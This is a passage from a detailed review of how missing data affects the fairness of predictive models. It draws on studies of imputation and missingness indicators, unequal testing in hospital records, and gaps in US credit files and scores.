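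Feng and colleagues tested linear models on census and defendant data, creating gaps by each of Rubin's three mechanisms. When the gaps were MCAR or MAR, keeping the mask did about as well as imputing first. When they were MNAR, indicators and products were clearly better, especially in accuracy. On the school survey, whose gaps are real, all three methods beat imputation with one fairness algorithm, but with the other, indicators helped only marginally, and products gave the highest accuracy along with a larger difference between groups. The more elaborate methods seldom did much better than plain indicators, so indicators are the sensible first choice.

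These gains require a fairness algorithm that knows each person's group and outcome during training and limits the difference between groups. For this reason, Feng and colleagues used only students whose race and mathematics score were on file. Without such a limit, training uses the indicator only for accuracy, which leads to the 42.5-point difference in the loan example. Feng and colleagues' results therefore don't support adding indicators to an ordinary group-blind model to make it fairer. They also don't settle whether a blank should count against anyone.

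Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, estimated the best accuracy that any classifier could reach on a dataset at a given level of fairness. Existing fairness algorithms came close to that limit on standard datasets with enough complete records, but they were much less effective when groups had different patterns of missing data. When one group has many more gaps, Wang and colleagues advise collecting the missing data before trying a more complex model.

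### Are records with gaps fairer?

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also argued against deleting records with gaps. In census, defendant and Titanic data, they compared how often different groups had favourable outcomes, separately for records with and without gaps. In all six comparisons, the difference between groups was smaller among records with gaps. In the census data, the difference between the shares of men and women with high incomes was 11.2 percentage points in records with gaps and 19.9 in complete ones. They concluded that records with gaps are "fairer" and asked why everyone was deleting them.

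Other researchers reject that reading. In *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques*, Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025) point out that favourable outcomes may be rarer for everyone with gaps in their data. If 30% of men and 10% of women have high incomes, the difference is 20 points. If those rates are halved to 15% and 5% among people with gaps, the difference is 10 points, although men are still three times as likely to have a high income. In *Still More Shades of Null*, Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2025) object that fairness is a property of a model's decisions, not of a row of data.

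Results from the models that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues trained support these objections. A decision tree trained only on defendants with gaps in their records treated men and women almost the same, but its accuracy was 55.5%, about the same as always predicting the more common outcome. A model that treats everyone alike because it has learned almost nothing will always score well on demographic parity. Training on all records instead of only complete ones reduced the group difference in four of the six comparisons, but by at most 1.3 points, and each reduction was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

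They also compared deleting incomplete records with filling the gaps with the average or most common value, across six types of model. Filling usually made the models more accurate, but its effect on fairness was mixed. The best compromises between accuracy and fairness came mostly from filled data, which is a reasonable case for keeping incomplete records whether or not those records are fairer.

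### Studies that favour deletion

Bhatti and colleagues found the opposite, with deletion giving the fairest models on average. They took complete records of German credit applicants, US census incomes and Florida defendants, and created gaps at a rate of 50% by each of Rubin's mechanisms. They chose such a high rate because Caton and colleagues (2022) had found that varying the rate between 1% and 10% made no significant difference. They then either deleted incomplete records or filled the gaps with the most common value, a regression estimate or values from similar records, and trained four types of model without the protected trait.

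Deletion was most often the fairest method, as measured by demographic parity, equal opportunity and the difference in false positive rates. Filling gaps with the most common value or with values from similar records was the least fair. Random forests were fairer on average than logistic regression. The mechanism behind the missing data mostly had no significant effect, although it affected two of the three measures in the census data when sex was the protected trait. The German data was the only dataset where greater fairness generally meant lower accuracy.

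Bhatti and colleagues tested every model on complete records, so their experiment measures how gaps in the training data affect decisions about people with no missing data. It can't show how a model treats an applicant who leaves a field blank. A lender can't handle that applicant by deleting the incomplete record, because it still has to decide on the application.

Arif Khan and colleagues put gaps in both the training and the test data. They ran the largest comparison so far, covering 15 ways of handling gaps, seven datasets, six types of model and 29,736 combinations. They used no fairness algorithm and mainly reported the difference in true positive rates between groups, the measure behind equal opportunity. When 30% of the data had gaps and the same mechanism produced them in training and testing, most methods left a model about as fair as one trained on complete data. On a bank marketing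 dataset, for example, the difference was 20 points whether the model was trained on complete or filled data.

One exception was BoostClean, which repairs the data as part of training the model. It roughly halved the difference on the bank data and nearly eliminated it on an income dataset, but made it slightly worse on two other datasets.

Arif Khan and colleagues advise against deletion, mainly because it makes models less accurate and less stable. But on the bank data, deletion improved fairness when gaps were MAR or MNAR. They had designed those gaps so that disadvantaged people more often withheld information that could hurt their chances, and they think this is why dropping the records can help.

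They also found that fair imputation doesn't reliably lead to fair models. On a diabetes dataset with MAR gaps, four methods filled values about equally well for both groups, yet the models' true positive rates differed between the groups by 4 to 12 points. The loan example shows how this can happen, since a small change in a filled value matters only if it moves people across a cut-off.

Fairness became erratic when the rate or mechanism of the gaps changed between training and testing, which is consistent with Jeong and colleagues' Theorem 2. The popular method missForest preserved fairness under MCAR training only when the gap rates matched, and under MAR training only when they differed. This reversal looks more like noise than a real pattern, because the diabetes data contain only 952 people, about 320 of them in the test set, so a few patients can shift a group's true positive rate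 by several points. Either way, a developer's fairness test before release may no longer apply once forms, clinics or applicants change.

### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the answer:

| Study | Origin of the gaps | Gaps in test records | Group difference limited in training | Main fairness measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez-Plumed and colleagues | Real, but few | Yes | No | Demographic parity |
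| Jeong and colleagues | Real in the school survey, otherwise artificial | Yes | Yes | False negative or false positive rates |
| Feng and colleagues | Real in the school survey, otherwise artificial | Yes | Yes | False negative rates, equalized odds |
| Bhatti and colleagues | Artificial | No | No | Demographic parity, equal opportunity, false positive rates |
| Arif Khan and colleagues | Artificial | Yes | No | True positive rates |

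The missingness mechanism matters most for studies that keep the mask. If gaps carry no information about the outcome beyond what is in the recorded fields, imputation loses little, which fits the small differences Feng and colleagues found under MCAR and MAR. Bhatti and colleagues saw little effect of the mechanism, as did Arif Khan and colleagues, but both teams compared ways of filling or discarding gaps. None of their methods gave the model a separate indicator for each gap, so their results can't contradict a finding about the value of keeping the mask.

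Even a single model can look fair by one measure and unfair by another. With 0.28 filled in for missing debts, the lender's rejection rates differ by 2.5 points overall and by 3.2 points among repayers. Among defaulters they differ by 14.6 points, with group A rejected more often. The model would therefore count as nearly fair under demographic parity or equal opportunity, but not under equalized odds.

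Imputation can also distort measurements of fairness. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that when a developer fills in missing outcomes, an algorithm can reduce the measured group difference by exploiting errors in the filled-in values, while the true difference stays the same.

Most of the gaps in these experiments are artificial, so the researchers decided how much a gap would reveal. In one of Arif Khan and colleagues' scenarios, family history of diabetes is missing for 25% of people who have such a history and 5% of those who don't. Different rates would make the same gap more or less informative. Arif Khan and colleagues criticise earlier studies for deleting values at random from two overused datasets, the census and defendant data, and rightly call for gaps that resemble real behaviour. But realistic gaps are still invented, and they know of no dataset with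 real gaps whose causes are documented well enough for their tests.

The school survey is the only dataset in these comparisons with many real gaps. In its data, Jeong and colleagues found some advantage in letting a model use the gaps while limiting the difference between groups, as did Feng and colleagues. The advantage was modest and varied with the fairness algorithm, and the evidence comes from one survey of American teenagers.

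## Medical records

Hospital records contain far more real gaps than the school survey, and many of them exist because staff decide whether, when and how often to take a measurement. A model can learn from those decisions even if it never receives any results.

### Test orders and survival

In *Biases in electronic health record data* (2018), Agniel, Kohane and Weber tested whether an order for a laboratory test was associated with the patient being alive three years later, whatever the result. They used the records of all 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals over one year in 2005 and 2006. They found an association for 233 of the 272 common tests they checked, or 86%. With so many patients, even a weak association is statistically significant, so this percentage does not show how strong the associations were.

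Agniel and colleagues then compared two ways of using a test to predict whether a patient would survive. One used the test's result, and the other used the time of day and day of the week when doctors ordered it and how often they did so. For 118 of 174 tests (68%), the timing predicted survival more accurately than the result. This makes sense if a doctor who orders a blood count at three in the morning is usually worried about the patient, while one who orders it at ten on a weekday is often doing a routine check. Agniel and colleagues conclude that hospital records are unsuitable for many research questions unless researchers account for these ordering habits, but that models can also use the habits to learn about patients' health. The study did not compare groups of patients, so it shows that gaps in medical records are informative about health, but not that they are proxies for protected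 traits.

According to the 2026 review *Discovery of data quality issues in electronic health records*, gaps become more informative on a patient's second and third days in intensive care, when doctors order tests more selectively. The review also cites an analysis in which missingness indicators made up more than 40% of the predictors chosen by automatic selection methods.

Other gaps come from how data is processed rather than from clinical judgement. In *Informative missingness* (2023), Tan, Getzen and colleagues compared missing laboratory results for 69,939 COVID-19 patients at 15 sites in three countries. Changes in the gaps over time looked useful for identifying severe cases. But the researchers also found mapping problems at seven of the sites, which typically means that a site's own test codes don't match those of the shared dataset. A result missing for this reason carries no information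 about the patient's health, but in pooled data it helps identify the hospital. Because hospitals serve different populations, the gap could then act as a proxy for a protected trait.

### Three causes of unequal gaps

Vincent Jeanselme and colleagues, in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, describe three ways in which care can leave more gaps for one group than for another. The examples here are adapted from theirs:

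| Cause | Example | What the gap depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer access to care | A patient's insurance does not cover an annual check-up | The patient's group |
| Guidelines developed for other groups | A guideline calls for a heart test only after symptoms typical of men, and a woman has different ones | Recorded symptoms, which differ between groups |
| Testing on suspicion | A doctor orders a test because the patient looks unwell | The missing value itself, or facts nobody recorded |

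In Rubin's terms, gaps caused by poorer access to care or by clinical guidelines can be MAR (missing at random), because the record may contain the patient's group and symptoms that explain them. Gaps that depend on a doctor's suspicion are usually MNAR (missing not at random). If a developer deletes the patient's group to make a model group-blind, gaps caused by poorer access can become MNAR too.

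The meaning of a blank also depends on its cause, as with patients B and C, whose cholesterol results were missing for different reasons. A model learns one average effect for all such blanks. If most blanks in the majority group come from doctors who saw no need for a test, and most in a minority group come from poor access to care, the model will underestimate the minority group's risk.

*Missing by omission* (Goyder, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026), an essay on heart disease in the UK, argues that free care doesn't remove the access problem. People in deprived areas miss more appointments, and many never receive a diagnosis of high blood pressure or raised cholesterol. Payment rules make this worse. A bonus scheme lets general practices exclude patients from their quality targets, and practices in poorer areas exclude more. The funding formula is based mostly on workload, so a practice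 whose patients seldom attend receives less money.

Goyder and colleagues contrast this with the work of Julian and Mary Hart, who measured the blood pressure of every adult in the Welsh village of Glyncorrwg. After 25 years, premature mortality was 30% lower than in neighbouring villages. The comparison can't separate the effect of measuring everyone from the effect of the care that followed. Measuring everyone also leaves no missing readings for a model to use as a proxy.

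### How much testing differs between groups

Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, counted measurements for 23,426 adults in MIMIC-III, the Boston intensive care database. They adjusted the averages for severity of illness and for other demographic traits. In the first 24 hours, Black patients had fewer measurements than White patients:

| Adjusted average, first 24 hours | White | Black | Difference |
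|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure readings | 34.2 | 32.8 | −4% |
| Oxygen saturation readings | 30.6 | 28.8 | −6% |
| Temperature readings | 11.7 | 9.7 | −18% |
| Haematocrit tests (share of red cells in the blood) | 2.75 | 2.49 | −9% |
| Hours without an oxygen reading | 2.6 | 3.1 | +19% |
| Hours without a temperature reading | 14.9 | 15.8 | +6% |

Hispanic patients had 32.4 blood pressure readings. A 2024 draft of the study, *Implicit Bias in Critical Care Data*, reports 34.5 for Asian patients, about the same as for White patients. Most laboratory tests showed no consistent difference by race.

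Some differences by age were as large as those by race. Patients aged 65 and over had 12.2 temperature readings, compared with 9.7 for those aged 18 to 30, but older patients had fewer laboratory tests. Men had about one temperature reading more than women. Differences by insurance, language and marital status showed no consistent pattern.

Missing vital signs would be weak proxies for race on their own. In an average hour, the oxygen reading was missing for 12.9% of Black patients and 10.8% of White patients, so a blank in that hour identifies race with an AUC of only 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. Blanks over a full day can identify race better, but even with counts for several vital signs, Velichkovska and colleagues reached an AUC of only 0.57.

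The figures also come from an unusual set of patients. Shi and colleagues included only patients with an arterial line, a tube in an artery that measures blood pressure continuously, and so excluded 25,606 others. The database contains vital signs that nurses check and record roughly every hour, so a missing reading may be due to a busy ward rather than a decision about the patient.

They then predicted whether a patient would die within the next 12 hours. A model that used only the number of measurements and the hours without them had an AUC of 0.76. A model that used the values and background facts had an AUC of 0.85, and combining all of this information raised it to 0.86, which was not a significant improvement. The counts are informative, but they mostly duplicate information in the values. They acknowledge that they did not test whether measurement patterns explain any link between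 demographic traits and death. Their study shows that gaps are unequal and predict death, but it does not show that a model treats Black patients differently because of them.

By contrast, the study of sepsis patients by Pradhan and colleagues found that the odds of a lactate test on the first day were 1.19 times as high for Black patients as for White patients (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.34). The study covered 15,601 patients in MIMIC-IV, a newer edition of the Boston data. If 60% of White patients had the test, about 64% of comparable Black patients would have had it. The number of repeat tests did not differ significantly by race, but women had 6% fewer than men, and privately insured patients had 7% more than others.

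Both studies adjusted for illness and circumstances, which is the right way to find out whether staff treat similar patients differently. But a model can learn from any difference that its own inputs don't account for, and these differences can be larger than the adjusted ones. In the sepsis study, patients with a planned admission had 70% more repeat lactate tests than those without one. Planned admissions made up 20.0% of White patients' stays and 11.1% of other patients' stays. That gap alone would give the other patients about 5% fewer repeat tests than White patients. The adjusted comparison removes this difference, but a model can still use it if its inputs don't include how each patient was admitted.

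Unadjusted comparisons show a more consistent pattern. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), Chang, Sjoding and Wiens compared 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients in MIMIC-IV. Black patients were significantly less likely to have seven of the nine common tests studied, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays, and the other two showed no significant difference. In the matched emergency visits that Chang and colleagues studied later, most of the difference in blood count testing disappeared.

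Some medical records have few gaps in any racial group. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (2025) examines a model that predicts emergency visits and unplanned hospital stays. Apart from two neighbourhood measures that require an address, every field was missing for fewer than 5% of patients. The model still identified a smaller share of future emergency visitors among Hispanic patients than among African American patients, and so little missing data is unlikely to explain the difference. Patients of unknown race had the most incomplete records, with 17% of their data missing, but an audit by race can't assign them to a group.

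### What models do with unequal gaps

The studies of testing by Shi and colleagues, Pradhan and colleagues, and both teams led by Chang measured whether gaps were unequal. Gaps must be unequal to act as a proxy, but finding out whether a model uses them requires comparing predictions.

Jeanselme and colleagues made such a comparison, first with simulated patients. They used four methods:

- **Median:** fill each gap with the middle value of the recorded results.
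- **MICE** (multiple imputation by chained equations): estimate each missing value from the patient's other fields, with some random variation, repeat this ten times, and average the predictions of the ten resulting models.
- **Group MICE:** do the same, but also use the patient's group to estimate the missing values.
- **Group MICE Missing:** add missingness indicators to Group MICE.

Each simulation had 10,100 people, of whom 100 belonged to a minority in which the illness showed itself differently. One input was complete and the other had gaps, which came from one of the three causes. The best method for the minority depended on the cause:

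| Cause of the gaps | Who had gaps | Result for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer access | Minority only | Group MICE was better than MICE; adding indicators did harm |
| Guidelines developed for others | Minority only | MICE was better than Group MICE |
| Testing on suspicion | Majority only | No clear difference between MICE and Group MICE; adding indicators helped |

When poorer access caused the missing data, MICE and Group MICE had similar AUCs for the whole population, but their AUCs for the minority differed by 0.1. Only one person in 101 belonged to the minority, so this difference barely affected the overall AUC. Each test set contained about 20 minority members, too few for a reliable AUC from one simulation, so the researchers averaged the results of 100 simulations.

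In the poorer-access case, missing-data indicators caused harm by acting as a clear proxy for minority status, though the case was artificial. The gaps were designed to depend on group membership and not on illness. Only minority members had gaps, so any record with a gap had to belong to one of them.

The real data were more complicated. They came from 36,296 adults in MIMIC-III who had survived their first day in intensive care. The researchers used the latest value of each of 67 laboratory tests from that day to predict death within the following week. The model with indicators for missing values had an AUC of 0.786, compared with 0.738 to 0.748 for the other three, so knowing which values were missing improved its predictions considerably.

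MICE and Group MICE were almost equally accurate overall, at 0.742 and 0.738. But if a hospital gave priority to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk, using Group MICE instead of MICE would halve the priority given to Black patients. It would also double the gap between Black and other patients in the share of high-risk patients the model missed, to the disadvantage of Black patients. Of the four methods, Group MICE would produce the smallest such gap between men and women but the largest between publicly and privately insured patients, in favour of the publicly insured.

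These results show that an apparently technical choice can decide who gets care. Group MICE is given the patient's group directly, so the results don't show missing data acting as a proxy for it. They are also a reason for caution about the advice to include every variable that helps explain the missing data. Mathur and colleagues' rule would favour using the group here, but doing so made predictions worse for Black patients.

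The averages from the same data give some idea of what the indicators could add. The last column is the number of the 67 tests for which a patient had no result:

| Patients | Test orders on the first day | Different tests | Blank fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died within the week | 7.57 | 37.22 | 29.8 |
| Survived | 5.68 | 40.80 | 26.2 |
| Black | 5.24 | 40.94 | 26.1 |
| Other | 5.86 | 40.52 | 26.5 |
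| Women | 5.54 | 40.75 | 26.3 |
| Men | 6.03 | 40.41 | 26.6 |

Patients who died had more orders but a narrower range of tests, perhaps because staff repeated a few urgent ones. A model that counts orders or blank fields would therefore predict higher risk as either count rises. Black patients had fewer orders and 0.4 fewer blanks than other patients, so both kinds of model would predict slightly lower risk for them. This difference in blanks is much smaller than the 3.6 between patients who died and those who survived, so the total number of blanks could have only a small effect by race, though individual tests may differ more.

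### Indicators in a palliative care model

The strongest evidence from a clinical model comes from *Missingness and Equity of Clinical Model Predictive Performance* (2023), Teeple's doctoral dissertation at the University of Pennsylvania. Teeple studied models that hospitals were already using or piloting. One predicts the risk of death to help decide which patients should be offered palliative care. Teeple compared several ways of handling missing laboratory results, including missingness indicators, multiple imputation and a separate model for each pattern of missing results.

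None of the methods removed the disparity between Black and White patients. The disparity was largest with indicators and would have directed more palliative care to White patients. This fits the argument that indicators improve fairness only when training also limits the difference between groups, as in Feng and colleagues' experiments.

Because only the handling of gaps changed, the increase must come from how the model used them. That makes a proxy effect plausible but doesn't prove it. If doctors' test orders track risk more closely for White patients, the indicators would predict death better for those patients without acting as a proxy for race. Separating the two explanations would require checking whether each gap still predicts death among patients of the same race. The data also came from a single site.

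### When a short record means less information

Gaps in medical records can harm a group even if the model learns nothing from the gaps themselves, because the missing information would have improved the prediction. Emily Getzen and Qi Long described such a case in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. People with poor access to care may visit several clinics, so each clinic has only part of their history. Nobody knows how much is missing from a real record, so Getzen, Long and their colleagues deleted entries from real records to simulate different levels of access.

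One study simulated gaps in medical records by deleting related entries together, because a record that lacks a diabetes diagnosis often lacks the insulin prescription as well. If a simulation deletes only the diagnosis, the model can still infer the disease from the prescription, and the gap looks less harmful than it would be in practice. With the more realistic gaps, models did poorly for patients with low access to care, and the effect was worse for Black patients than for White patients. The difference was strong in predictions of high blood pressure and diabetes.

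The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* reports that a study of asthma in children found a similar pattern with real gaps in the data. Relevant records were missing for 41% of children from poorer families and 24% of those from better-off families. The models' balanced error rate, which gives equal weight to errors on children with and without asthma, was 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter as for the others. The review attributes this partly to the missing records. Neither study isolates a proxy effect. The remedy for lost information would be more complete records, not a rule against the model using blanks.

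### Empty problem lists in a triage model

TriageGO recommends how urgently an emergency patient needs care. Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore introduced it in 2016, and other US hospitals followed. It predicts admission to hospital, an emergency procedure, and death or intensive care. Its inputs include age, vital signs, the main complaint and the problem list (the part of the record where clinicians note a patient's conditions), but not race.

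Like other records of diagnoses, the problem list has hidden missingness, so conditions that nobody entered usually lower a patient's predicted risk.

In *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance* (2023), Teeple, Smith and colleagues tested the effect on 61,782 visits. They trained a version of the model on problem lists as they stood at triage. Then they gave it two versions of each test patient's list, the one from triage and the fuller one from the end of the visit or hospital stay. For predictions of admission, the results changed as follows:

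| | Black patients: triage list | Black patients: final list | White patients: triage list | White patients: final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with an empty list | 35.6% | 24.1% | 36.3% | 20.4% |
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Admissions the model missed | 41.7% | 27.3% | 38.5% | 22.6% |
| False alarms among patients not admitted | 19.9% | 22.6% | 26.4% | 31.6% |

The fuller problem lists raised the AUC by about 0.06 in both groups. They also raised predicted risks, so the model missed fewer admissions and gave more false alarms. False alarms increased more for White patients, whose lists had gained more entries. Teeple and colleagues conclude that problems missing from the lists are unlikely to cause large racial differences in this model.

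That conclusion is reasonable for the gaps that the final lists could fill, but those lists were also incomplete. Black patients more often left before anyone saw them (15.1% of visits, compared with 12.6% for White patients) and more often went home from the emergency department without admission, so clinicians had less opportunity to add conditions to these patients' lists. The test may therefore understate what is missing for Black patients.

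The analysis may also overstate the benefit of a full list of a patient's conditions. Some conditions arise during a hospital stay, so nobody could have known about them at triage. The researchers repeated the analysis without updating two such conditions, sepsis and acute kidney injury, and found much the same results. But admitted patients also spend longer with clinicians, who can add old conditions as well as new ones, so a long final list is partly a result of the admission that the model is meant to predict.

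An entry for a condition may indicate contact with doctors as well as illness. Nine of the ten most important conditions were associated with higher predicted risks, but ordinary high blood pressure was associated with lower ones. High blood pressure doesn't protect people from serious illness, but a patient with this entry may have a regular doctor. The study didn't test this explanation, and other differences between the patients could produce the same association. The entry was on the list in 22.9% of Black patients' visits and 15.5% of White patients' visits.

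### Untested patients recorded as healthy

Unequal testing can also distort the outcome that a model learns to predict, because developers often record untested patients as healthy. Suppose 10 of every 100 people in each of two groups have an infection, and doctors test eight of those ten in group A but only five in group B. The training data then show infection rates of 8% and 5%, and a model whose inputs distinguish the groups will underestimate the risk in group B. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens studied when such errors make a model rank patients less accurately in one group than in the other. Under their assumptions, the ranking is equally accurate if the groups have the same inputs and the same relation between inputs and illness, because the model cannot distinguish them. If one group has a higher risk, testing too few of its members can make accuracy differ between the groups. When too few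 members of the lower-risk group were tested in their simulations, the two groups' AUCs differed by at most 0.01. Accuracy can also differ when an illness has different signs in each group and doctors' testing rules don't match the signs in one of them. Missingness indicators cannot correct these labels, and an indicator for the test itself makes it easier for the model to reproduce the errors.

### Gaps in models that hospitals use

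At least one hospital has used a model that treats missing test results as information. Duke University Hospital's early warning score predicts which patients on ordinary wards will die or need intensive care within 12 hours. The original model classifies each laboratory result as low, normal, high or unknown, so a missing result can itself raise or lower a patient's score.

*Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models* (Sun, Engelhard and colleagues, 2024) compares this design with alternatives, using the hospital's data on 105,198 stays. Patients deteriorated in 4.7% of them. Five of the 12 laboratory tests were missing about half the time, and the other seven about 90% of the time. Methods that allow for informative gaps were the most accurate. For networks that follow a patient over time, the best approaches were the "unknown" category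 and a learned code for missing values.

Sun and colleagues ranked methods of filling in missing test results by overall AUC. For models that consider each 12-hour period separately, the best method was to carry forward the last result and fill any remaining gap with a normal value. Pradhan and colleagues regard filling with normal values as a likely source of bias. The two findings don't conflict, because a method can have the highest overall AUC and still be wrong more often for patients who went untested because of poor access.

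Indicators also did best in *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), which concerns bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that deliver drugs into a large vein. They generally gave the best ranking of patients and the most accurate probabilities, and took the least time to prepare. But according to the study, indicators work only as long as the reasons for missing data stay the same. Those reasons can change when a hospital adopts a new policy or when doctors adapt to the model.

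Suppose a model has learned that patients without a lactate test are usually healthy. If the hospital then cuts back on lactate tests to save money, more seriously ill patients will go untested, and the model will underestimate their risk. Doctors who trust the low scores may order even fewer tests. If the hospital cuts tests at only one clinic, the errors will mainly affect people who live nearby.

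## Credit files and the law on missing credit information

A lender can't obtain a credit history for someone who has never borrowed, whereas a hospital can order a test that is missing from a patient's record. US lenders rely largely on files that three companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep on consumers. Gaps in these files are more common among young, poor, Black and Hispanic people. Since the 1970s, US law has governed how lenders treat a few of these gaps. In 2026, the federal government withdrew a broader rule that could have covered the rest.

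### How a credit file takes shape

Banks, card companies and other lenders report their customers' accounts to these agencies. An agency tries to match each new account to an existing file, using details such as the date of birth. If it finds no match, or more than one, it opens a separate file. *Data Point* (Brevoort, Grimm and Kambara, 2015), a study for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), calls these "fragment files". One agency had about 236 million files in 2010, when the country had 235 million adults. Some people's files look short only because part of their history is in another file.

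A scoring model uses the file to rank people by how likely they are to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years. It can fail to produce a score for three reasons:

- **No file:** no lender has reported an account for this person. The CFPB calls such people "credit invisible".
- **Insufficient file:** the file has too few accounts, or they are too new.
- **Stale file:** the accounts show no recent activity.

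"Thin file" is a looser term for a file with little in it. A thin file can still have a score, though usually a less reliable one.

People with no file may still have borrowed, because payday and car title lenders generally don't report to the three agencies. Brevoort and colleagues found that people aged 25 to 50 had more than half of the stale files, so most of these files don't belong to pensioners.

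### Who has no file or no score

The CFPB's 2015 study estimated that 11% of adults, or 26 million people, had no credit file. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025) reports that this figure was nearly twice the true one. The original data lacked files that contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, so the study counted people with only such files as having none. The study also wrongly included files that contained only lenders' enquiries, and removing them would have raised the estimate from 11% to 12%.

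| Share of US adults (%) | 2010, first published | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file | 11.0 | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| Insufficient file | 4.2 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Stale file | 4.1 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| Scored | 80.7 | 81.6 | 87.5 |

By 2020 about 7 million adults had no file, and roughly 25 million more had a file without a score.

Kambara and Luce give no figures by race, age or income, so the 2015 study remains the source for those, errors included:

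| Adults in 2010, before the correction (%) | No file | File without a score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Black | 15 | 13 | 28 |
| Hispanic | 15 | 12 | 27 |
| Low-income neighbourhoods | almost 30 | 15 | about 45 |
| Upper-income neighbourhoods | 4 | 5 | 9 |

The totals are probably more reliable than the separate columns, because the correction mostly moved people from "no file" to "no score" and lowered the national total only from 19.3% to 18.5%.

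Credit files don't record race, so Brevoort and colleagues inferred it from census tracts (small neighbourhood units). They assumed that everyone of the same age in a tract was equally likely to lack a file. If 100 people in an age group had no file and the group was 15% Black, they counted 15 of the 100 as Black. They think this method probably understates how many Black and Hispanic people lack a file, because the pattern they saw between tracts probably holds within them too.

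On these numbers, a missing score distinguishes Black from White adults with an AUC of only 0.56, while the AUC for distinguishing people in low-income neighbourhoods from those in upper-income ones is about 0.68. A missing score is most strongly associated with age. More than 80% of 18- and 19-year-olds had no file or no score, compared with less than 40% of people aged 20 to 24, and the share rose again after 60. Racial differences also appeared within age groups. Among people aged 25 to 29, about 11% of Black adults had no file, compared with about 6% of White adults.

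Some lenders seem to treat a missing score as a reason for refusal. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines the applications that LendingClub, an online lender, received in 2012. Of these, 23,097 (about 6%) had no standardised credit score, and none led to a loan. The company's minimum score was 660, so a missing score had the same result as one below the minimum. Some scores may be missing because LendingClub didn't record them for applications it had already rejected on other grounds. Either way, the company never learned whether these applicants would have repaid, so a model trained on its loans could not have corrected a policy of refusing them.

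### Less precise scores

Most applicants do have a credit score, but it is less accurate for some groups than for others. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured the difference and estimated its effect on mortgage approvals. They combined TransUnion files on 50 million people with property deeds, data on lenders, and a marketing database of names and addresses. They inferred minority status from name and neighbourhood, and defined low income as the bottom quarter of estimated incomes.

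Nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a mortgage. Blattner and Nelson therefore checked whether applicants fell 90 days behind on another debt, such as a credit card or car loan, in the following two years. This is a rough substitute, because among people who did get a mortgage, it identified only 35% of those who fell seriously behind on their mortgage payments.

Measured this way, VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, had an AUC of 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. The AUC was 0.868 for applicants in the top three quarters by income and 0.787 for those in the bottom quarter.

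The cause could be a model that suits the majority better, or files that contain less information. To find out, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 219 items from the credit files of 364,979 applicants. If the first explanation were right, training a separate model for each group should have narrowed the difference. Using XGBoost, the difference between minority and non-minority applicants was 0.047 with a shared model and 0.048 with separate ones. Giving both groups equal weight in training did not meaningfully narrow it either.

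The contents of the files explained more, with file length, past defaults and the mix of accounts together accounting for 46% of the difference by minority status and 53% by income. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two.

Missing information is only part of the problem. Blattner and Nelson counted a file as thin if it had fewer than nine accounts over the person's lifetime or less than ten years of history. They found that 43% of minority and 30% of non-minority applicants had thin files. Thin files without any late payments were about equally common in both groups (14% and 15%). Nearly all of the difference came from thin files that included a serious default, which 24% of minority and 11% of non-minority applicants had. Many minority applicants therefore have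 a short record with a serious default and little else to offset it.

### How much of the approval gap this explains

Blattner and Nelson next modeled a lender that combines the credit score with everything else it learns about an applicant. US regulators periodically examine banks on their lending in poorer areas, and banks lend more freely just before an examination. Blattner and Nelson used this extra lending to estimate how good the lender's information is. The extra borrowers are near the approval cut-off, so their default rate shows how risky such applicants are. If they default far more often than the average borrower, the lender's information must separate good risks from bad ones well.

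The random error in the score turned out to be 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others, measured by its standard deviation. The researchers then simulated a market in which scores were equally precise for both groups, while true risks stayed as they were:

| | Approval gap now | Approval gap with equal precision |
|---|---|---|
| Minority and non-minority applicants | 17.1 points | 9.1 points |
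| Low-income and higher-income applicants | 17.8 points | 17.0 points |

Precision thus explains nearly half of the gap for minority applicants and almost none of it for low-income applicants. The claim in the paper's abstract about halving disparities for "disadvantaged groups" is too broad. The low-income estimate is also less certain, because the examinations had a weaker effect on lending to that group.

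*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* finds that differences in recorded risk explain most of the racial disparities in refusals, leaving a gap of only 1 to 2 percentage points. This is consistent with Blattner and Nelson, because lenders can treat identical files identically even when one group's files are less informative about applicants.

### Imprecision is not a proxy effect

An imprecise credit score leads lenders to refuse some applicants who would repay and approve others who would default. Blattner and Nelson estimated that both errors were more common among minority applicants. With a proxy effect, by contrast, a blank in the credit file would itself lower the score of everyone who had it, because people with such blanks more often belong to a group with a higher default rate.

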